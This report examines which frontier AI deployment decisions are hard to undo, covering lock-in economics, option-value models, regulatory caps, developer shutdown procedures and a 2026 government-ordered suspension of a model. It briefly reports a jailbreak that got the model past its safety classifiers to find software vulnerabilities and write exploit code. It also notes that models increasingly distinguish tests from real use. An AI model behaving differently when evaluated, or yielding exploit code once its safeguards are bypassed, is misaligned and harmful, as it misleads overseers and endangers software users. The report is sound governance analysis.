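# Fast deployment, slow reversal: which frontier AI decisions are hard to undo, and what undoing them costs

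## What makes a decision quick to take and slow to undo

Some decisions about artificial intelligence take days to make and months or years to undo, and a few are permanent. The difference matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because people keep learning what such a model can do long after its launch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can escape notice until after deployment. A developer that finds such a problem late will want to reverse the deployment, but how far it can do so depends on the commitments it has already made.

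### Four commitments

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very large set of learned numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Most users don't have a copy and instead use a hosted model, which runs on servers belonging to its developer or to a cloud company (a firm that rents out computers over the internet). They reach it through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most releases leave out the training data and the training process.

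Four commitments matter here. Developers make the first two when they offer a hosted model to users and when they publish a model's weights. Organisations that use AI make the third, integration, when they build a model into critical work such as processing claims or running a hospital's records. The fourth is a long contract for computing power (the chips, buildings and electricity that models need). It can include a purchase obligation, which is a duty to pay for future capacity whether or not the buyer still wants it.

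Reversal means ending a commitment and restoring the previous situation as far as possible. The 2026 suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reversed a release, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude reversed an integration.

### Reversal time and reversal cost

Reversal time runs from the first sign of a problem to the completed reversal, and it has three parts. Detection is the time it takes someone to recognise that the sign indicates a problem. Decision is the time it takes the people with authority to agree to act. Execution is the time it takes to carry out the reversal.

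Any of the three can dominate. A developer can monitor a hosted model, so it has some chance of spotting misuse early. Tse and colleagues note that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer observe who uses the model or for what. Detection may then depend on an outsider noticing harm. The decision can also be slow because the evidence is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed in the meantime. A company deciding whether to withdraw a profitable product on partial evidence faces much the same dilemma.

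Reversal cost also has three parts: the harm that continues during the reversal, the cost of switching to something else, and the residue, which is whatever no reversal can remove. If a fault does damage at a steady rate, the harm during the reversal is that rate multiplied by the reversal time, so halving the time halves the harm. A faster reversal does not reduce residue that already exists. For example, if a developer deletes a file an hour after publishing it, the copies that strangers made in that hour remain.

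An insurer might use a hosted model to read and sort incoming letters and draft replies. If a manager learns that the model has been misreading a certain kind of claim, an administrator can disconnect it in under a minute. But the letters keep coming, the clerks who used to sort them have moved to other jobs, and the payments software requires input in the old model's format. A replacement model responds differently to the same instructions, so engineers have to rewrite and retest them. Somebody also has to find and reopen the claims that went wrong. The reversal may take months unless the insurer kept a fallback, which is a tested substitute (another model, other software or a manual procedure) that can take over at once.

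Survey evidence suggests that the example is plausible. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In it, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system within the past year but kept the application around it. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% found it close to a configuration change, although many companies have installed software that lets an engineer switch models by editing one line of code.

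These figures describe swaps in general, and an emergency swap could be faster or slower. A company in a hurry may cut corners and finish sooner. Marshall says firms often go back to their old model when an upgrade disappoints, but a company cannot do that if the old model was the problem. Companies also do not always choose when to swap. *Your Model Is a Dependency* (Soto Valero, 2026) warns software developers that a hosted model can change its behaviour under the same name and that its supplier will retire it on a published schedule.

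### Quick decisions, gradual commitments

A decision to use AI can be quick even when the commitment that follows builds up slowly. The insurer may have approved its first trial in a week. Another department then copied the trial, the clerks left one at a time, and the payments software came to rely on the model's format only after an update two years later. If removing the model also takes two years, the commitment took as long to build up as to undo, and only the first decision was fast.

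Economists have a well-known account of how small, quick choices can add up to a commitment that nobody chose as a whole. In a 1989 model by W. Brian Arthur, which Puffert describes in an encyclopedia article on path dependence, people choose one after another between two techniques, A and B. Some people initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and others the reverse. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technique add one point to its value for everyone, because popular techniques have more compatible equipment, more trained users and more accumulated improvements. A person who prefers B by two points will therefore choose A once A is more than twenty adoptions ahead. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead keeps growing.

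In that version neither technique is better for everyone. Arthur's second version is more troubling. Technique A starts at 10 points and gains one for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains three. After 30 adoptions each, they would be worth the same, and after 90, B would be worth 31 and A 19. But the first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A, and the next person faces almost the same comparison, so B is never adopted. Each choice is quick and sensible, but together they lead to lock-in, a state in which leaving a product or supplier costs more than staying, even when a better choice exists.

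The most famous illustration of this idea is the economic historian Paul David's account of the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) attributes the layout's persistence to three conditions that arose with touch typing in the late 1880s. First, keyboards had to match typists' training. Second, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each new machine made the training more useful to typists. Third, typists could not easily unlearn what they had learned. Changing the machines, meanwhile, was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted them to the typists. David mentions an Apple computer sold at the time with a built-in switch that instantly changed its keyboard to a version of the rival Dvorak layout, but he doubted that many owners would use it. The switch could not change typists' habits, and the insurer faces a similar difficulty.

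The four commitments build up at quite different speeds. A developer loses control of published weights as soon as others have copies. A purchase obligation binds once it is signed, although the buildings may take years. Use of a hosted model grows person by person, and unevenly. According to Bengio and colleagues, by February 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, with adoption above 50% in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Withdrawing a model everywhere at once would therefore disrupt some places far more than others. Whether a commitment takes longer to undo than to make has to be shown case by case.

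### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people do not know what to change. By the time the harm is plain, in his words, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but whole societies had arranged themselves around the car.

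*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, applies the argument to AI. It warns that where companies keep deploying systems in critical infrastructure, people may recognise the undesirable consequences only after significant harm. It adds that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He had little faith in better forecasting, so he advised people to expect mistakes and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little damage, and when they can correct it quickly and at low cost. These conditions already cover detection, harm in the meantime, execution and switching cost.

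Collingridge also made practical suggestions, several of which Genus and Stirling list in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: keeping a range of options open, choosing many small units over a few very large ones, and preferring options with low fixed costs when the cost of a remedy is unknown. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Collingridge drew on cases such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle to identify four features of inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, high capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. A large data centre built for AI has all four. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an expert assessment, makes a similar point about AI's physical infrastructure, where long-lived, expensive assets create inertia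 and are hard to change once they are in place.

Collingridge identified a further trap in energy planning that buyers of computing power might recognise. According to Genus and Stirling, he called it the "hedging circle". Planners who fear a shortage assume demand will grow quickly and build for it. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. This makes overbuilding look like the smaller mistake, because everyone counts the cost of a shortage but few count the cost of building the wrong thing.

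Croy identifies a weakness in this advice. Corrigibility costs money, and to decide how much to spend on it, a developer needs some idea of what monitoring will cost, how much damage an error will do and how long correction will take. Collingridge says nobody can know these things early. In 1908, for example, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees, so developers should use what they have and, while they know little, make sure that at least some of the options they pursue are correctable. This seems about right for frontier AI in 2026. Developers are no longer completely ignorant, since companies have swapped models often enough to produce figures like those in Marshall's survey, but those figures are limited.

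### One-way and two-way doors

Business readers are more likely to know the idea from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. In a letter to shareholders (passage reprinted in FS's *Unconventional and Determined*, 2024), he distinguished "one-way doors", decisions that are irreversible or nearly so and call for slow deliberation, from "two-way doors", decisions that small groups should make quickly because they can be reversed. He was mostly worried about slowness, and was warning large organisations against using one heavy process for every decision (NOBL, *How Jeff Bezos Frames Decisions for Speed and Inventiveness*). Gupta (2017) retold the idea in *Fortune* under the heading "Any decision can be undone", which is more than Bezos claimed.

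Publishing weights is the clearest example of an AI decision that can't be undone. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise states that nobody can recall open models after release. The other three commitments are less clear-cut. A hosted model is easy to withdraw on launch day but becomes harder to withdraw as customers build on it. This happens without any new decision, so a company that correctly judged the launch to be reversible may be wrong about it a year later.

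### Is lock-in weaker than it looks?

The main objection to Collingridge is that societies have often brought technologies under control after they were widely deployed, which his dilemma seems to rule out. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, examines some forty years of experience and finds the tension between knowledge and control real but "not as disabling" as its starkest versions imply. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then cleaned them up. Civil aviation became very safe, and civilian nuclear power, Collingridge's prime example, has a far better safety record than people in the 1970s expected. In both industries, competent organisations run the risky systems under close monitoring, with several layers of protection.

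This is good evidence against fatalism, but it applies to only part of the AI case. The article counts catching up late as success only where the damage is not sudden or irreversible, and it places AI among the loosely defined technologies whose risks are hardest to manage. Hosted frontier models somewhat resemble nuclear plants because a limited number of operators control the machines and can monitor them, but this is much less true of models whose weights have been published.

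A related dispute concerns QWERTY. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that the layout is inferior to Dvorak's. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued against Arthur's second model that if B will be worth 31 and A only 19, B's owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. They concluded that people with foresight will usually escape a bad path whenever escape is worth its price. Puffert replies that people lack this foresight with new products. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David (1997) called Liebowitz and Margolis's classification of such cases misleading for policy.

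Much of this dispute is irrelevant to reversal costs because it concerns whether markets settle on the wrong product. A company that has to withdraw a model bears the cost of doing so even if the model was the best choice available, and the experiments Liebowitz and Margolis favour suggest that retraining typists would never recover its cost. Their argument about owners does apply to AI, because every hosted model has a supplier with a reason to help a rival's customers move, whereas Arthur assumed techniques that nobody owns or promotes. Nearly half the respondents in Marshall's survey reported a swap within a year, which also suggests that, for ordinary business software, lock-in more often means that switching takes some weeks' work than that it is impossible.

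The table sets out the starting position for each commitment.

| Commitment | Who decides | How fast | Who can reverse it | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a hosted model | The developer | The launch is a single step; use builds up afterwards | The developer, or a cloud company for the copies it hosts | Harm already done, outputs in circulation, work that users built around the model |
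| Publishing weights | The developer | One upload; binding once others hold copies | Nobody in full; the developer can take down only its own download page | Every copy and every altered version |
| Building a model into critical work | The organisation using it, often one team at a time | Each step can be quick; dependence may take months or years to form | The organisation, given a fallback or the time to build one; a supplier can force the change by withdrawing the model | Lost manual skills, changed procedures, past decisions that relied on the model |
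| Signing a long contract for computing power | The buyer and the supplier | Binding on signature, after negotiation; construction and payment can run for years | Both parties by agreement, or one of them where the contract allows it | Money already spent, any payments or exit fees still due, specialised buildings and equipment |

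## How the cost of undoing changes the decision to deploy

Collingridge told people to prefer decisions they can correct, but Croy complained that this gives no guidance on how much to give up for correctability. Economists can offer some guidance, having studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, at first about forests and highways and more recently about AI. They treat irreversibility as a cost that the benefits of a choice sometimes outweigh. The size of that cost depends on what people will learn later and how they will learn it.

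### Forests and factories

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who does not know what the forest will be worth can replace the unknown value with its average and then compare costs and benefits as usual. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible choices too often, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk. The shortcut ignores the option of keeping the forest this year, learning more about it, and then deciding whether to build. Building the road now removes that option because the forest cannot be restored. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, made a similar argument about developing land.

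Environmental economists call this kind of option value "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for it: the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and delay brings information.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the argument to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's 1990 paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* gives a simple example. A firm can spend $800 on a factory that will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. With future income discounted at 10% a year, building now is worth $300 on average, so the textbook rule is to build. But waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386 today. Building now gives up that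 option, so the firm should count its value as part of the cost of building.

If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build now, because the lost year of income would outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake. Still, a project may have to do much better than break even to be worth starting. In simulations with reasonable parameter values, McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

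Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the forest and factory versions are formally equivalent, and stressed that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting. The case for caution can also fail when people care a great deal about keeping their benefits steady over time, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way" (quoted in Fisher and Hanemann 1985, *Quasi-Option Value*), so they did not claim that irreversible actions are always wrong.

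### A worked example

Suppose a developer must choose between deploying a new AI model now and waiting one period. The amounts below can stand for millions of dollars or any other measure of benefit. Deploying now earns 4 in period one. In period two, the model earns 10 if it is harmless (probability 0.8) and loses 30 if it is harmful (probability 0.2). A developer that waits earns nothing in period one, but learns whether the model is harmful before period two starts and deploys it only if it is harmless.

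Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Irreversible deployment is worth 4 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 6. A developer that asks only whether the launch is profitable on average will go ahead, and will on average be 2 worse off than if it had waited.

Now suppose the developer can withdraw a harmful model at the start of period two for a reversal cost of R, which covers continuing harm, switching and residue. R is hard to estimate. Deployment is worth 4 + 8 − 0.2R, or 12 − 0.2R, which beats waiting if R is below 20. If R were above 30, the developer would do better to leave the harmful model running, so deployment is never worth less than 6.

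The limit of 20 is five times what the developer earns in period one, because the developer pays R only if the model proves harmful, which happens one time in five. More generally, deployment beats waiting when R is below 4/p, where p is the probability of harm.

This also answers Croy's question, at least for the example. If R is 25, the best choice is to wait, which is worth 8. If the developer can cut R to 15 before launch, deployment becomes the best choice and is worth 9, so the preparation is worth up to 1. Cutting R again, from 15 to 5, is worth another 2, although it does not change the decision. The drop from 25 to 20 gained nothing by itself, because deployment was still no better than waiting. A developer with a very high reversal cost may therefore gain nothing from small reductions.

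Economists measure option value in two ways, which give different figures here. Fisher and Hanemann compare the value of waiting with and without the prospect of learning. Without it, the developer would have to deploy in period two with no new information, and waiting would be worth 8 − 6 = 2. With it, waiting is worth 8, so the quasi-option value is 6. They call this a "shadow tax" on development because a decision maker who ignores the prospect of learning would need to subtract 6 from the value of irreversible deployment to choose correctly. The OECD instead compares waiting with the best choice that commits the developer today. This gives 8 − 6 = 2, which is the most the developer should give up for the chance to wait and learn.

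### Learning by waiting and learning by deploying

So far, the developer has learned whether the model is harmful just by waiting. If only deployment can reveal this, a developer that waits knows no more in period two than in period one. Waiting is then worth 2, so even irreversible deployment is better, since it is still worth 6.

| How people find out whether the model is harmful | Wait | Deploy, with no reversal | Deploy, with reversal at cost R (up to 30) |
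|---|---|---|---|
| Time or research reveals it without deployment | 8 | 6 | 12 − 0.2R |
| Only deployment reveals it | 2 | 6 | 12 − 0.2R |

Much of the dispute between people who would wait and people who would learn by deploying is about where information about a system's problems will come from. The two sides can agree about the probability and size of the harm and the cost of reversal, and still reach opposite conclusions. A 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months so that labs and outside experts could develop shared safety protocols. That is a good plan if the experts can learn what they need from research and testing, but most of the six months would be wasted if the important problems appear only once millions of people use a system.

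Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls the two sources "lab learning" and "learning by doing". Most real cases fall somewhere between them. Suppose that tests during the waiting period catch a harmful model with probability λ and never flag a harmless one. In the worked example, waiting is then worth 2 + 6λ, and it beats irreversible deployment only if the tests catch more than two-thirds of harmful models. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This weakens the case for waiting, because the test results become less reliable, but it also weakens the case for deploying, because a developer will more often deploy a harmful model without knowing it.

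Gans thinks learning in the lab works best where a product behaves the same way in a test as in real use, and worst where the outcome depends on how people respond. In schools, generative AI may make assessment harder and discourage students, but over time it may also give them new, personal ways to learn. The immediate effects are much easier to measure in a lab than the long-term ones.

Fisher and Hanemann addressed this issue in the 1980s, after critics pointed out that development can itself produce information. They accepted that an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore site holds oil. But they argued that uncertainty about environmental damage is usually different, since biologists can study a forest's plants without felling the trees. They also asked how much development it takes to get the information.

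In the worked example, the value of a small trial depends heavily on how likely it is to reveal a harmful model. Suppose the developer deploys to a share s of users, cannot reverse that part, and expands to everyone in period two unless it has found a problem. If releasing to any share of users is enough to reveal whether the model is harmful, the plan is worth 8 − 2s. A release to 1% of users is then worth 7.98, almost as much as waiting with perfect tests. But if, as Gans assumes, the chance of discovering a harmful model equals the share of users who have it, the plan is worth 2 + 10s − 6s². That value is highest when s is five sixths, and a release to 10% of users is worth less than 3.

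In Gans's two-period analysis, learning by doing speeds up adoption whenever people can reverse it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4 per period. Without any learning, a planner should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. If full adoption reveals whether the AI is harmful and the planner can then withdraw at no cost, the limit rises to 40%, because the planner risks only one period of damage. If adoption is irreversible, a planner who expects a net benefit should slow down to avoid getting stuck with a harmful AI, but one who expects a modest net loss may adopt a little in order to learn. Learning in the lab never gives a planner a reason to speed up adoption.

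### How fast society should adopt

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) contains the best-developed argument for slow adoption. It models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

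In their illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors that have switched to the new technology would then be unable to switch back, and would suffer damage of between one and five times their output. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the probability to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first, and the others as confidence grows. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

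If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption starts sooner, after roughly 9 years instead of 18 by the model's equations, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one more quickly. But full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. Also, when growth is nearly as fast as the 4% rate at which the planner discounts the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so a few years' delay loses little of it. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

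In Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, private companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A single tax on using the technology can slow adoption in every sector, but it cannot make a sector with high social damage adopt last. A regulator can do that by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

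The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on rough inputs and on the strong assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors adopt the technology, so they are not forecasts or targets. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made this assumption for simplicity, and Gans replaces it. Their analysis also requires the growth rate to stay below the discount rate, so it does not cover an AI-driven boom.

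### Rules for a regulator who knows less than the developer

In practice the developer usually learns first, and the regulator may not know what the developer has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for the rule that gives the best worst-case result across everything the developer might learn. They assume that development is irreversible and that, given the same evidence, the developer wants to go further than the regulator does. The best rule combines a fixed fee for taking part with a hard quota on how much the developer may experiment. Below the quota, the developer pays no extra tax for further development.

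The fixed fee leaves the developer free to respond to bad news. If the developer, the keener party, wants to stop, the regulator will too. The quota addresses what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism". A developer that sees no disaster may stay just hopeful enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. They show that this can lead to unlimited losses under a tax that simply rises with the amount of development. A regulator that is also learning can raise or lower the quota as its view of the risk changes.

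In their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) assume that people learn both as a technology scales up and as time passes at a given scale. Some side effects, for instance, might become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for long enough. With both kinds of learning, the best rule is a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A developer may stay below the cap to keep the option of stopping later, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never leaves society worse off than if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. The cap is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator will have no reason to abandon halfway.

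Both papers assume that a technology can never scale back down. That assumption fits published weights well but is too strong for a hosted model, which a developer can withdraw at some cost. A regulator that applied the same cap to both would probably be too strict with hosted models or too lenient with open ones. The proofs also don't settle where the cap should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave those questions to democratic debate.

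They also say that the 2023 call for a pause "seems premature" with hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The second reason is relevant because it suggests that much of the learning came from building and deploying. The absence of harm is a weaker reason, because in the worked example irreversible deployment turns out well four times in five and is still the wrong choice when waiting would have revealed the danger.

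### Deploy, pilot or wait

A company deciding whether to adopt AI faces a smaller version of the problem, in which the irreversible part is mostly money and engineering work. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) describes three choices for the company. It can deploy fully now, at a cost it will never recover. It can wait to see how good AI becomes before deciding. Or it can run a limited pilot, which earns nothing immediately but teaches its staff skills that will make a later deployment more valuable.

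The decision to deploy depends heavily on how easily the company can upgrade what it installs. In one of Tewari's illustrations, the company expects AI to improve by 80% by the next period. If its system would capture only a fifth of that improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If the system would capture four fifths, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. Faster progress can be a reason to delay, because a system that is hard to upgrade then goes out of date sooner. A pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds add more to the later deployment than the pilot costs. The company may learn almost nothing it can reuse from a polished demonstration tied to one model's current interface.

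The figures are illustrative, and Tewari works at an investment firm focused on AI and business software that may hold affected investments. The analysis assumes that the company knows in advance how much a pilot will teach it, and that it will drop the project if deployment no longer looks profitable, which real firms may be reluctant to do. It also leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. A pilot that makes sense for the company could still be a poor way to discover dangers to the public, for the reason the 10% release illustrated.

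### Where the argument fails

The case for waiting is easiest to make when delay costs only money. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If a model would help doctors catch a disease earlier, the patients who die during a delay are a permanent loss too. If waiting in the worked example does harm H on top of the lost earnings, the highest acceptable reversal cost rises from 20 to 20 + 5H, and once H is above 2, even irreversible deployment is better than waiting. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming.

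A rival may take away the option to wait. Pindyck's example is a market with room for only one firm, which a competitor is about to enter. In the worked example, if there is more than a 25% chance that a rival will take the whole market while the developer waits, waiting is worth less than 6 and irreversible deployment is the better choice. Waiting may also fail to prevent the harm if the rival releases an equally dangerous model. But a rival's launch can reveal the danger to everyone, including a developer that held back. Competition weakens the case for waiting most when the first company to launch keeps the customers and the others learn little from watching it.

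Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats a rival's progress as a deadline. His scenario uses the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which estimates that if the leading developer stopped, its closest rival would catch up in roughly 12 months. Gan assumes that full-speed development takes 18 months, so the leader has at most 30 months. To keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a fixed ceiling, safety research must reduce the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57. This would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed rate of progress, even with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

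Where both are possible, Gan finds that a developer can do its safety research first and then catch up, because its computing power keeps growing. If that power quadruples in a year, a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half. If safety research is just productive enough for one version of this plan to work, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures rest on the forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. They do show that a pause is valuable mainly for what people learn or fix during it. Models already in use remain dangerous in the meantime.

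The last difficulty is that the probabilities may be unknown. In the worked example, irreversible deployment beats waiting only if the probability of harm is below about 13%. The highest acceptable reversal cost, 4/p, is also sensitive to the probability, falling from 20 when it is 20% to 8 when it is 50%. Real estimates vary far more than this. For the most extreme risks from AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper cites a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by a factor of about 100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that, even if advanced AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a planner should develop it only if the immediate risk of extinction was below 0.28%. The paper treats 1% as an estimate from the very bottom of the range among AI experts. On its assumptions, a planner who accepted even that estimate should refuse, while one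 who put the risk at 0.1% should go ahead.

Waiting may help, since the OECD notes that delay can reveal the probabilities themselves, but it gains nothing if they will stay unknown. Koh and Sanguanmoo's rules avoid part of the problem because they work regardless of what the developer learns or how fast. But a regulator still has to set the first quota or cap, and in both papers that calculation starts from an agreed probability that the technology is harmful.

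## Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's servers

A developer has the best chance of keeping a deployment easy to reverse when it hosts the model itself, because nobody has to track down copies and the developer can restrict one part of the service while the rest keeps running.

### Ways to restrict a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out the first full framework for these decisions. It defines a "deployment correction" as any restriction that a developer places on a model after release, and it describes five kinds. A developer can restrict particular users, by blocking an account or a whole country (as OpenAI once did with Italy) or by allowing only an approved list. It can limit the amount of use, for example by capping requests per hour. It can weaken the model, perhaps by filtering out dangerous answers or shortening the text it can handle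 at once. It can prohibit certain uses, such as high-stakes ones, or disconnect the model from the web and other software. It can also shut the model down, by taking it off the market for a while or destroying it.

Restricting a model does less damage to customers than shutting it down, but requires more information. A developer has to know who belongs to a group of users before it can block them, and what its customers are doing before it can enforce a ban on a particular use. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but people who reach the model through another company's app may not be.

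One framework for withdrawing a model, adapted from cybersecurity, has four steps: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. To prepare, a developer works out how its model could cause serious harm, what evidence would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model, and who may order that. It also arranges fallbacks with customers in critical fields and writes its right to restrict the model into their contracts. Otherwise, a contractual promise to keep the service running could push the developer to bring back a dangerous model too soon.

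Monitoring means testing the model again after release, checking requests and answers automatically, and collecting reports from outsiders. Alarm thresholds are hard to set because staff who see too many false alarms start to ignore all alarms. During execution, the developer contains the problem, alerts the authorities and moves critical customers to their fallbacks. Containing a problem can be much quicker than fixing it. For example, a developer can close a misused account at once, but may need a long time to change the model so that nobody else can repeat the misuse. During recovery, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outside experts, and decides whether to bring the model back. It also considers refunds and investigates why it missed the problem.

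A hypothetical scenario illustrates how preparation speeds up a decision. In the middle of the night, a model starts giving answers unrelated to the questions. The share of answers that users mark as unsatisfactory passes a preset limit of 3%, and the system automatically cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 am the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, but the response plan allows the team's leader to order a full shutdown without asking anyone.

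Companies may hesitate to withdraw a model because a shutdown breaks customers' products, reduces the developer's revenue and may send customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues expect this reluctance to grow as more people depend on a model and use it for more sensitive work.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend against cyberattacks. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block potentially harmful requests and answers.

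Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to express concern that the models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but Anthropic refused.

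Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

The restriction applied to only one group of users, but Anthropic cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can block most people in a foreign country by their internet addresses, but an address does not reveal the nationality of someone in Ohio.

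The Decoder reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, which would have set the deadline at about 6:50 pm. The shutdown took longer. Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, announced that Anthropic had asked it to cut off all users in every region. IsDown's outage record, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), gives a time that corresponds to 9:26 pm Eastern if it uses Coordinated Universal Time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. He got a normal reply just before 9:58 pm and an error a minute later, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

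The reversal took less than two days from Jassy's call, and most of that time was spent on the decision. The newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model.

### What took over

The error message Willison received named an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a replacement. Opus 4.8 was already answering requests that the classifiers had flagged, according to *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours*, a guide for developers. The guide predicted that Opus 4.8 would give comparable results in most applications. It also said that resending a failed request would not help, so customers whose software called Fable 5 by name had to change the software.

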